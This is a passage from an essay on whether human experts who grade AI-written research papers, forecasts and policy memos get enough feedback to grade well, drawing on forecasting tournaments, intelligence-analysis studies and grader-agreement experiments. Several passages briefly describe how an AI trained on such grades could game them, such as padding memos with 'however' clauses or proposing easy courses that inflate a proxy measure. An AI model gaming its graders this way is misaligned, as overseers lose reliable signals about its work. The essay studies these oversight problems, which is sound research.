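Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. Researchers who had written those papers, and so knew the answers unusually well, then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing for a conference. They gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

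These graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approach to the question, and there were only two papers. Still, another reader can verify most of their objections. One agent tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal exists, which the grader called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied and used a measure that may have been circular. An expert can find errors like these in single steps of the research, without waiting to see how it turns out.

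The AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections, but mixed them in with minor ones, so the agents gave them all about the same weight. The human graders may have been better at knowing which objections were serious enough to reject a paper. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or simply reject everything. The same uncertainty applies to the human graders, who had no good AI paper to assess either.

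Before they shared any results, Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their coauthors to predict what would happen, a step more graders could take.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% chance (median) that a paper would earn a weak accept or better | neither did |
| 60% chance (median) of smaller findings that interest the authors | both had some |
| Agents would take shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't (10 of 12) | they did |
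| Agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve (9 of 11) | they solved every engineering problem but one |

The coauthors' predictions about judgment held up, but their prediction about engineering didn't, perhaps because they were remembering earlier agents. Two runs are too few to show how good they are at forecasting, but this is the right sort of record to keep, and the results came back within weeks.

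In most studies of how experts see AI research, the experts don't learn whether their judgments were right. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half papers that people published in 2026, without being told the source. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals scored only 4 points lower on presentation but about 20 points lower on expected success (50 against 71).

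That is the reverse of what Si and colleagues found. Their reviewers at first expected the AI's ideas to work better than the human ones. Reviewers may have become better at judging AI proposals since then, but the comparison has also changed, because a published paper describes a method that has already worked. Reviewers this time also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, against 39% of the human papers, so some of the 20 points may be a penalty for sounding like an AI.

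Zhong and colleagues found that reviewers had the lowest expectations for proposals that resembled nothing the field later published. They take this as a sign that the proposals were weak rather than overlooked. But reviewers who judged mainly by familiarity would give the same scores, and nobody has run the proposals to find out which explanation is right.

The experts in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) could check their judgments only against each other's. Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 AI-written research proposals, with four people rating each one. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a colleague agreed only 53% of the time. After pairs of researchers discussed their ratings, agreement was 68% for judgments in which they felt strongly confident but 49% across all judgments, so discussion alone didn't raise agreement. The benchmark keeps only 92 pairs of proposals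 with clear differences in score, and agreement on those is about 77%.

Baig and colleagues also went through the recorded discussions to see why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. In 23% they had different beliefs about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in a new setting. An experiment could settle many of those disagreements, but the researchers had only each other's claims to go on. In 21% they gave different weight to things like importance and novelty, and no experiment will settle those disagreements.

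### What a grader of research can and can't learn

Some of the cues needed to grade research do exist, since models trained on thousands of comparisons with known results can often predict which of two methods will do better on a benchmark. These cues seem to be weak, specific to one part of a field, and hard to put into words. Nobody has yet shown that reliable cues exist for the larger question of which problems are worth the effort.

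Researchers get poor feedback on their grading, but much of it could be improved. A lab that wanted better graders could apply the precautions described earlier to small experiments, which give results quickly. Very few labs seem to do so. Graders instead hear their colleagues' opinions, and mostly learn to agree with them.

Stationarity is the weakest point, at least in machine learning. GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in 2021, learned very little from the same 6,000 pairs that took GPT-4.1 to 77%. It was a generally weaker model, but Wen and colleagues suspect that its outdated knowledge was part of the reason. Human graders face the same problem with every new wave of methods. The plans they grade are also increasingly written by AI systems, and an ambitious plan from an AI system doesn't mean the same thing as one from a person.

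These are reasons to use researchers as graders mainly to check steps. When an expert says that a conclusion doesn't follow from the data, or that a comparison is missing, a second expert can usually check the objection. She may also be right that a plan is promising, but her experience is little reason to believe it unless someone has kept a record of how such predictions turned out.

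## Do experts in strategy and policy get the feedback needed to grade reasoning?

Researchers have kept such records for political experts since the 1980s. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists how likely various events were within one, three or five years, some in their own field and some outside it, and waited to see which occurred. Readers often summarize his book on the results, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), as proof that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

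Tetlock rejects that summary. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) notes that the experts struggled to beat well-educated people from other fields, even on questions in their own specialty. They also struggled to beat a rule that assumes leaders, policies and economic indicators will change as often as they did before. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) adds that the experts outperformed undergraduates but were overconfident and did not improve with experience. Even the best experts explained only about 20% of the variance in outcomes, and good statistical models did far better.

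These experts had studied politics for years, but probably few of them had ever put a number on a prediction and seen it scored. A specialist who writes that unrest "could" spread can't be proved wrong, so she learns nothing about her judgment from what happens.

### What a scoreboard changes

Between 2010 and 2020, IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, ran tournaments that forced forecasters to be specific. One question asked whether the United Kingdom would leave the European Union before 1 November 2019. Every question had a closing date and exactly one answer that would turn out true, and most closed within weeks or months. Forecasters gave probabilities, and the organisers scored them with the Brier score:

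*score = (f − x)²*

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%.

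*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports on two years of a forecasting tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 predictions about 199 events. Some people were consistently more accurate than others. Accuracy was higher among people who were more intelligent, knew more about politics or were more open-minded, and among those who were trained in probability or worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Teams did roughly 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis research finds*.

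A tournament like this is a kind environment by Hogarth's definition, because forecasters learn what happened even when they had thought an event unlikely, and their forecasts don't affect the result. The feedback is also fast. Someone who answered every question would have seen 199 outcomes in two years, about as many as it takes to establish a cue with a correlation of 0.2. But the questions covered many subjects, so forecasters would have seen far fewer outcomes relevant to a cue that works only for elections.

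The organisers assigned training and teamwork at random, so we can be fairly sure that both help. They don't seem to have withheld scores from anyone, so the tournament can't show how much people learned from the feedback itself. The volunteers were also cleverer and better informed than the general population, and they made forecasts rather than grading the reasoning behind other people's forecasts.

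### Analysts who did better than expected

The most careful check so far of intelligence analysts' forecasts found them very accurate, although Shanteau had listed the profession among those that perform poorly. Mandel and Barnes studied 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each firm prediction a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two outside experts later determined what had happened.

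The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of 1,514 forecasts. Always predicting the more common result would have been right about 60% of the time, based on the published variance of the outcomes. The forecasts explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 20% for Tetlock's best forecasters, and senior analysts did better than junior ones.

The comparison with Tetlock is not quite fair, because these analysts wrote their own questions and could avoid those they knew nothing about. But their forecasts were nearly as good on the questions that other experts classed as harder. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, looked at 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 it could, after translating words like "likely" into numbers. Accuracy was again very good, and the study found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main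 reason.

The unit didn't regularly score its analysts, so their skill must have come from something else. They followed one region for years and could see within a year whether most of their predictions came true. They also had to defend each forecast to a manager. Mandel and Barnes think this pressure explains a good deal of the analysts' skill, but nobody has tested that.

The analysts' one persistent fault was underconfidence, which a running record of their accuracy would have shown them. Events they rated at 75% happened closer to 90% of the time, and moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the scale cut the average error in their probabilities from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

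Anyone who wants to grade reasoning should look at what Mandel and Barnes could not score. The analysts' reports contained 3,881 judgments:

| Kind of judgment | Share |
|---|---|
| Forecast with a number and a clear outcome | 40% |
| Forecast with a number but an ambiguous outcome | 10% |
| Forecast too vague to have a number | 10% |
| Conditional forecast ("if X happens, Y is likely") | 15% |
| Explanation of why something happened | 25% |

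Arguments depend on conditional forecasts and explanations, and a process grader spends much of her time judging them. The 94% figure doesn't measure how good analysts are at either.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Some of Tetlock's questions covered much longer periods. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, in the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change in 40 places. He counted people as experts if they had worked on the topic professionally. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. By 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea had declared themselves nuclear powers, and borders had changed in 9 of the 40 places.

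| Forecasters | Average Brier score | Wrong when they said over 50% | Wrong when they said under 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 0.034 | 23% | 2% |
| Others, on proliferation | 0.057 | 45% | 4% |
| Border experts | 0.097 | 24% | 9% |
| Others, on borders | 0.092 | 27% | 10% |

The proliferation experts beat the others, and also beat a formula that was given in advance the rate at which countries would go nuclear. They also raised fewer false alarms, although their profession gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger. The border experts did no better than anyone else. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, the proliferation experts' lead was larger for longer-range forecasts.

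Tetlock and colleagues call this a proof of concept and list its weaknesses, including small samples, a crude scale and questions chosen to give forecasters a chance of being right. The largest problem is that only three countries changed status. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey and time span as separate evidence, but someone who was right about Pakistan over ten years was bound to look right over 25 years as well.

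If the proliferation experts' advantage is real, it can't have come from feedback on 25-year forecasts, because nobody had any. A plausible explanation is that a bomb programme needs things like centrifuges and enriched uranium, which follow stable physical rules and which specialists learn to look for, whereas borders depend more on wars and political bargains. The two groups of experts had similar credentials, so a developer who had hired both in 1997 would have had no way of knowing which one to believe. This difference between neighbouring topics is an example of fractionated expertise, and it took 25 years to become visible.

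### Does skill on short questions carry over to long ones?

If accuracy on short-term questions predicted accuracy on long-term ones, a developer could test graders on questions that resolve within a year and trust the best ones on questions that take thirty. The 25-year study gives this some support, since experts who had an edge at five years kept it, and accuracy fell faster on questions about borders, where experts had no edge. However, the study compared only two topics.

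The same study also shows how a good record can fail to help. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, so their better score depends on a single event not happening. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%, so knowing who had the better record doesn't tell us what to believe about that period.

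The most direct test comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some questions were about the next few years and some about 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions to resolve.

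Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with what people believed about risks by 2100.

That last result shows that accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of long-term views, so a developer can't use their records to choose between those views. It doesn't show that short-term skill is useless over the long term, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. The participants also differed little in accuracy, which makes any correlation hard to find. Most of the 38 questions resolved in favour of the status quo or the trend, so a high score may mostly reflect a habit of expecting little to change, which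 doesn't help in predicting rare catastrophes.

Discussion didn't settle these differences either. In the same tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. The two groups argued for four months with an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Two forecasters who disagree about 2100 can each follow every step of the other's argument and still weigh it differently, unlike mathematicians arguing over a gap in a proof.

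### Grading the reasoning itself

Nearly all of these people were making forecasts. The US intelligence services also employ people to grade reasoning with a detailed rubric. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false reports about Iraqi weapons, Congress required standards for good analysis. An office now rates reports on criteria that include whether the analysts describe their sources properly, explain uncertainty, consider alternatives and argue logically.

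*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different raters would give the same report the same score. The 15 raters had, or were working towards, advanced degrees in the humanities, and all had experience of marking essays. In two hours of training, they discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the rubric. Each then rated 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems.

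The reliability of a single rater was 0.37, which means that about 37% of the variation in scores came from differences between the reports and the rest came from who was rating. Averaging three raters' scores raised reliability to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. Dropping one poor criterion, the use of charts and images, improved the reliability of three raters' average score almost as much as doubling the number of raters.

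Low reliability limits accuracy, because a score can't correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its reliability. Even if the rubric measured exactly the right qualities, one rater's scores could correlate at most √0.37 ≈ 0.6 with the reports' true quality. For three raters the limit is about 0.78. Professional raters may do better than these humanities students, but real reports are also harder to grade than invented problems that contain all the information needed to solve them.

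Nobody knows how close the raters came to the limit, because Marcoci and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy. One of the rubric's criteria is "makes accurate judgments and assessments", but raters can't know whether a new report's judgments are accurate. So they record whether the judgments are unclear, conditional or unconditional, which measures how definite they sound.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the intelligence services adopted their standards because respected insiders found them sensible, without testing whether they improve analysis, and that some of these standards could make it worse. A developer who writes a rubric for AI policy memos by interviewing eminent practitioners runs the same risk.

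### Do better reasons go with better forecasts?

The tournaments make it possible to answer this, because forecasters had to write a short rationale for each forecast. *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to score these rationales and compared the scores with each forecaster's accuracy.

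They looked for comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. The researchers trained a program to recognise reasoning like the second forecaster's. They also used an existing tool to measure how far a text deals with opposing considerations (roughly, how many "howevers" it contains) rather than adding reasons on one side ("moreovers").

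The best forecasters used more comparison classes, dealt more with opposing views and wrote more about the past. Training and teamwork, which make people more accurate, also led them to write rationales with more of these features. So written reasoning contains valid cues to good forecasting, and a grader could learn them from a short description instead of from decades of experience.

A grader would still be in a weaker position than Karvetski and colleagues. They averaged at least ten rationales per person to find out which people were accurate, whereas a grader usually has to judge whether a single argument is right. Intelligent people may also tend both to write this way and to forecast well. The forecasters had little to gain by writing "however" more often, because their scores depended mainly on their forecasts. But an AI rewarded by graders who like opposing views would soon mention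 some in every memo, and the cue would stop being informative, as the quotations did in the earlier example.

The comparison class may hold up better than the others because a grader can check part of it. She can look up whether the last missile launch was in 2017, though she still has to judge whether the 2017 launches are the right comparison for 2019.

### Executives and lucky bets

Business strategy has almost no forecasting tournaments, and few firms record what they expect to happen when they decide whether to enter a market or buy a company. In their McKinsey Quarterly interview, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein give several reasons to think that executives learn the wrong lessons from the results they do see. These are impressions rather than data, but they fit the research on feedback.

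Kahneman's main point is that some leaders are famous for successes they owe to luck, because all they did was take risks that a reasonable person wouldn't have taken. This can happen in an invented company with 200 managers, none of whom has any special insight, who each make three decisions. Half of them make cautious bets that gain $1 million 80% of the time and lose $1 million otherwise. The rest take long shots that gain $4 million 20% of the time and lose $1 million otherwise.

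On average, the cautious managers earn 1.8 million each and the gamblers earn nothing. But no cautious manager can earn more than 3 million, while about 10 of the 100 gamblers will win at least twice and earn 7 million or more. If the company promotes its ten best performers, nearly all of them will be gamblers. In hindsight, everyone, including the promoted gamblers themselves, will believe that these gamblers had foreseen their success.

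A developer who wants experienced executives to grade an AI's strategic plans will recruit from the people who got promoted. Klein adds that by the time executives reach the top, they are good at making others confident in their judgment, whether or not it has a basis. An interview for a grading job would probably not reveal whether it does.

Companies could find out by keeping records, but Kahneman doubts that leaders want to, because any such procedure would lead people to question their judgment. In his experience, leaders listen to his ideas with interest and then don't apply them. He is more hopeful about people who assess the decisions of others, and says that learning to criticise other people is almost the only way to learn to correct one's own biases. That counts in favour of graders, who do this routinely. It would help them notice a plan that ignores its competitors, a blind spot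 he calls common, but it wouldn't tell them whether the plan will work.

### A policy memo in six steps

The different kinds of evidence come together in an ordinary piece of policy work. Suppose an AI writes a memo that recommends paying employers to take on apprentices. It argues as follows:

1. Under the state's labour code, the employment agency may pay such subsidies.
2. Each apprenticeship will cost the state $6,000.
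3. Five thousand apprenticeships a year will therefore cost $30 million.
4. The legislature will approve the money in March.
5. Employers will create 4,000 places that would not otherwise have existed.
6. Ten years later, the former apprentices will earn 8% more than they would have without the scheme.

| Step | When the truth arrives | How clear it is | Could a grader have learned to judge it? |
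|---|---|---|---|
| Cited statute | now | clear, unless courts disagree about its meaning | yes, by reading it, ideally with legal training |
| Cost figure | now for the source, a year or two for the actual cost | clear | yes for the source, and partly for the forecast |
| Budget sum | now | completely clear | no experience needed |
| Predicted vote | months | completely clear | yes, if she records many such forecasts |
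| Employers' response | one to three years, if the bill passes | poor, because nobody sees what employers would have done anyway | only from schemes with a good comparison group |
| Effect after ten years | ten years or more | very poor | almost certainly not |

A grader can check the first three steps. If she reads the statute and finds that it covers only public employers, she has refuted the memo without needing to know how apprenticeships turn out. The cost figure is slightly harder. She can confirm that $6,000 appears in the source the memo cites, but judging whether the next scheme will cost as much as the last one requires a small forecast.

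Like a tournament question, the vote has a date and a yes or no answer. The tournaments and the Canadian analysts both suggest that people who follow a legislature closely can become good at such forecasts. A political adviser has probably seen hundreds of votes, and she will have learned more from the ones she predicted beforehand than from those she explained afterwards.

The employers' response is a conditional forecast, the kind that Mandel and Barnes had to leave out. If the legislature has a 20% chance of rejecting the bill, there is a 20% chance that the grader will never learn anything about step 5. If the bill passes, the agency will publish the number of subsidised apprentices, which is misleading. Suppose there are 5,000. Some of them would have got a place anyway, and employers may have relabelled existing jobs to collect the money. If only 1,000 places are really new, the memo's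 prediction of 4,000 was badly wrong, but an official who sees 5,000 apprentices will conclude that it was too low. After ten such schemes, she will be confident but no better at predicting them. Someone who had read studies comparing subsidised employers with similar unsubsidised ones would be better placed to judge the forecast, however many years she had served.

Step 6 has the same problem and a longer delay. In ten years the economy will have changed, and the agency will probably have redesigned the scheme more than once. It may not even be possible to score the forecast. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that people often phrase long-range forecasts too vaguely to score, and that statistics an agency reliably collects today may no longer exist when the forecast falls due. The grader can ask whether similar schemes raised earnings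 and whether 8% lies within the range they achieved. Experience could not have taught her anything else that would help her judge the forecast.

If a single grade for the memo weights all six steps equally, a correct statute, source and sum earn half the marks before anyone considers whether the policy will work. Suppose an ideally informed person would give the bill an 80% chance of passing, the predicted employers' response a 50% chance if it passes, and the predicted effect on earnings a 40% chance if employers respond that way. The whole argument then has a 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 16% chance of holding. A rival memo might recommend a scheme with a much better chance of working but lose marks for misquoting a cost.

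A developer who trains an AI on such grades will get memos with excellent citations, which are useful. But the grades for steps 5 and 6 will mostly reward predictions that sound right to graders who have never found out whether such predictions were correct.

### The verdict on strategy and policy

Valid cues exist for political events up to about a year away, and probably for some slower processes that depend on stable physical facts, such as the spread of nuclear weapons. There are also some valid cues for the effects of a policy or business strategy, mostly in studies with comparison groups. No one has shown that senior practitioners learn these cues on the job.

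Experts in strategy and policy get poor feedback on both short-range and long-range questions. Intelligence services and companies could score their people's short-range forecasts but seldom do, although forecasting tournaments have shown that scoring takes little more than clear questions, dates and a formula. For long-range effects, the answers would come too late even with good records, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that good short-term proxies for those effects are hard to find.

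Good forecasting records in strategy and policy can mislead because borders, alliances and laws change slowly. For years at a time the best forecast is that nothing will happen, and people who say so score very well. Then something changes quickly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it achieved in July 2025. Subject experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters were among the best-tested forecasters in the world, but the caution that had earned them their records misled them on a question unlike those they had learned it from.

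A developer can therefore use policy experts with some confidence to check statutes, sources and arithmetic, and can rely on their forecasts of votes and similar events if they have a scored record on such questions. Their opinion that a policy will work in ten years deserves about as much weight as the studies they can cite for it.

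## What can replace outcomes that arrive too late?

The studies a policy expert can cite describe completed schemes, so a grader can practice on them as well as use them as evidence.

### Practice on past cases

A developer could collect 85 past schemes that subsidised training, each with a study comparing subsidised employers with similar unsubsidised ones. For each scheme, the grader would read the original proposal, estimate the chance that earnings rose, note which cues she relied on, and only then see the result. By the earlier calculation, 85 outcomes are enough to establish a cue with a correlation of 0.3. At half an hour per case, she would finish in just over a week of full-time work. Following new schemes at ten a year would take eight and a half years, plus the ten years each scheme takes to show its effect.

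The best evidence for this method comes from the language model that practised on thousands of pairs of research ideas whose outcomes were known. Nobody has tried the method on people, who would probably also need someone to tell them which cues went with success across the whole collection.

Hiding the outcome from a grader is hard. If she recognises a fifth of the cases and judges 60% of the others correctly, she scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68%, which overstates her skill. The person who writes up the cases can also reveal the outcome. Like Fischhoff's readers, someone summarising a failed scheme will probably pick out the facts that seem to explain the failure. Using documents written before the decision avoids this problem.

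Old cases give fast, clear feedback, but they don't meet the condition of stationarity. People wrote the old proposals for an economy that has since changed, whereas the grader has to judge proposals by an AI. The developer could ask the AI to write a new proposal for an old problem, but the recorded outcome is only for the plan that somebody carried out. The AI may also have read about that outcome in its training data. And like a grader's own experience, a collection of old cases leaves out every proposal that nobody funded or evaluated.

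### Planted errors

A developer can test how well a grader checks steps by inserting a mistake into a piece of work and seeing whether the grader finds it. The PRM800K project tested its graders on similar items, solutions whose errors its researchers had already marked.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) planted errors in an AI grader's scores to test whether experts would notice them. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each criterion and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points off on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed any scores.

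The experts disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted scores and with 10% of the AI's correct ones. Larger errors were easier to catch, but even when the planted score was four points off, at the opposite end of the scale, the experts objected only 55% of the time. The planted errors should have been fairly easy to catch, because the researchers kept only those that someone could verify from the video.

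With these rates, an expert who objects is right 59% of the time if a quarter of the AI's scores are wrong, but only 19% of the time if one in twenty is wrong. A developer who plants many errors for practice may therefore teach graders to object too often in their normal work.

Twenty-six errors are also too few to rank individual graders. A grader who catches 44% of them could have a true catch rate of about 25% to 63%. It takes about 75 planted errors to distinguish a grader who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 44%. Planting that many is feasible, and the developer can use the test as training by showing graders each error they missed.

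Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They also collected bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that reviewers had caught. The planted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder to find, partly because someone had already found the natural ones. Neither collection contains the bugs that nobody notices, which are the ones a grader most needs to learn about.

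Planted errors also require someone to know the right answer, so they can't teach a grader to judge the steps of a thirty-year policy. An examination board can slip essays with agreed marks into a marker's pile, but those marks are the opinions of senior markers, so they teach the marker to agree with her seniors.

### Learning from a panel

A training method called ShadowBox openly relies on experts' opinions. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wanted to prepare firefighters for events that few of them had experienced, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. His trainees read a scenario that stopped at several decision points, where they ranked a few options and wrote down their reasons. They then saw how a panel of experts had ranked the same options, and why. When Hintze couldn't resolve a disagreement among the experts, he included the minority view.

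Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tested the method on about 60 Marines, using four scenarios about dealing with civilians abroad. Marines who saw the panel's answers chose its favourite option 46% of the time in their first scenario and 59% in their last. Those who worked through the same scenarios without the panel's answers reached 44% in their last. Each scenario had only three or four decisions, so the 15-point gap is about half a decision per person. In another trial, 30 soldiers improved from 48% to 58% in under an hour on a tablet, but the trial had no comparison group.

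The trainees moved closer to the panel, but how good that is depends on who was on the panel. The training was meant to teach Marines to seek civilians' trust, and Klein and Borders excluded five of their original eight experts because their answers didn't fit that approach. The five had a lot of combat experience but little experience of cooperating with civilians, so there was a reason to prefer the other three. Still, a panel of all eight might have taught the Marines something quite different. Klein and Borders, who both have ties to ShadowBox LLC, say it is uncertain how agreement with the panel translates into performance on the job.

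ShadowBox adds the experts' reasons to a simple answer key. Trainees write down what the panel noticed and they missed, which resembles task information. But this feedback is only as good as the experts' knowledge of the cues. Fire officers pass on lessons they learned from outcomes, while eminent policy advisers may have no such lessons about effects that take ten years to appear. A developer could choose panel members by how well their forecasts scored instead of by reputation, so that the panel would at least have tested knowledge about the near future to teach.

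### Early results

A developer can also replace a late outcome with an early one. For example, she might judge an apprenticeship scheme by the share of apprentices who finish their training, which she can measure after a year or two, instead of by their earnings ten years later.

Suppose a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with completion rates, and completion rates have a correlation of 0.4 with later earnings. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that her scores have a correlation of 0.2 with earnings. That is right only if her scores are related to earnings through completion and in no other way. Otherwise the true figure could be anywhere from

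0.5 × 0.4 − √(1 − 0.5²) × √(1 − 0.4²) = −0.59

to 0.99. She might, for instance, favour schemes with easy courses that nearly everyone finishes and that teach very little. The two correlations guarantee a positive relation only if their squares add up to more than 1, as 0.8 and 0.7 do. Few early results in policy or strategy are likely to be that good.

Measuring how well an early result predicts the late one requires past cases where both are known. The relation may later change, especially if developers train an AI on the early result and the AI learns to propose easy courses.

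Ought suggests a compromise for its business adviser. People first pick several actions that look about equally good in advance, and a predicted long-term measure is used only to choose among them. The AI then gains less by exploiting the measure, because it can't use the measure to promote an action that people would have rejected. But this relies more on people's foresight, which is mostly untested in strategy.

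### Plans made of tested parts

Ought's essay also argues that people can trust a plan or method by reasoning about its parts, without having seen the final results of very similar tasks. According to the essay, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Programmers trust an algorithm because they can reason about what each function does. Archaeologists trust their dates for the first stone tools because they can date the surrounding sediment from the magnetic record in its minerals.

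The essay gives no figures on how often projects built this way succeed, so its examples illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. The reasoning is plausible, but it still depends on outcomes. An engineer trusts a motor because people have run similar motors many times and seen what happened. Those outcomes came earlier, from small parts that give fast feedback, and the engineer reasons from the parts to the whole.

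Testing the parts of a plan separately can replace waiting for its outcome only if the parts are very reliable. If a plan has 20 independent steps that must all work, and each works 99% of the time, the plan works about 82% of the time. If each step works 90% of the time, that falls to about 12%. Each part must also behave in the plan as it did in the test, and someone must understand how the parts affect one another.

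Research plans meet these conditions in part. A laboratory can build an experiment from instruments, statistical tests and procedures that have worked many times before. A grader who checks those parts has good reason to trust the experiment's answer, but no reason to assume it will be the one the researcher hopes for, since the experiment is run to find that out.

Policy and strategy plans do worse because they depend mostly on how other people behave. In the apprenticeship memo, the legal power to pay subsidies and the agency's payment system may be well tested, but employers' behaviour isn't fixed. A pilot with 50 firms shows how those firms reacted when their competitors got nothing, and firms may react differently when all of them can claim the money. In business, a price cut that worked last time may fail because rivals remember it.

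Ought's approach also depends on splitting long tasks well. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, divided questions into subtasks, and people answered the subtasks that the model was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts and by 25 points on questions about long texts. It didn't rise on three sets of questions about whether someone was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues think the subtasks covered what the conversation was about instead of whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. The test had only 191 questions, so the exact gains are uncertain. But grading plans could plausibly fail in a similar way, because a grader could approve every part of a strategy without noticing that the parts don't together answer the question.

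### More graders

When outcomes are missing, more opinions are easy to collect. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 online workers judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five people was right 80.6%.

That gain is smaller than it would be if people made mistakes independently. In that case, the majority of five people who are each right 75.1% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. People evidently tended to get the same sentences wrong, either because those sentences were harder or because people shared a mistaken idea.

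A simple formula shows what more graders can and can't do. Call the variance of one grader's errors 1, and let *s* be the part that all graders share. The error variance of the average of *n* graders is then

*s + (1 − s) / n*

If *s* is 0.4, five graders reduce the variance to 0.52 and twenty reduce it to 0.43, but no number of graders will reduce it below 0.4.

The EduPanel study contains a clear case of a shared error. One biology video placed DNA copying in the first stage of cell division, when it happens before division begins. The AI noticed the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If each expert had had an independent 30% chance of noticing, all 12 would have missed it only about once in 70 times.

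A developer can use a statistical model to estimate each grader's reliability from the pattern of grades, without any known answers. Graders who usually agree with the others get more weight. This works well against carelessness. But if four of five graders approve any plan with an ambitious evaluation, and the fifth rightly ignores that cue, the model will rate the fifth as unreliable and give her grades almost no weight. Goldberg's models of single judges likewise kept each judge's mistaken weights on the cues. A few items with known answers would protect against the four graders' shared error, since the graders' weights could then depend on who was right.

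Fixed rubrics also reduce noise, though often less than hoped. Dong and colleagues gave their experts a rubric based on research about learning, but the experts' agreement was only 0.38 on Krippendorff's α. It rose to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores and reasons, but this is weak evidence of better grading because people who have all read the same comments will agree more whether or not the comments are right. The experts' average error also fell, from 0.87 points to 0.73, but the reference scores came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments. Against reference scores that left the AI out, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points, and some of that may have come from taking a second look.

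The people who write a rubric decide which cues count. If they share a wrong belief about what makes a plan good, the rubric makes every grader apply that belief more consistently.

### AI critics

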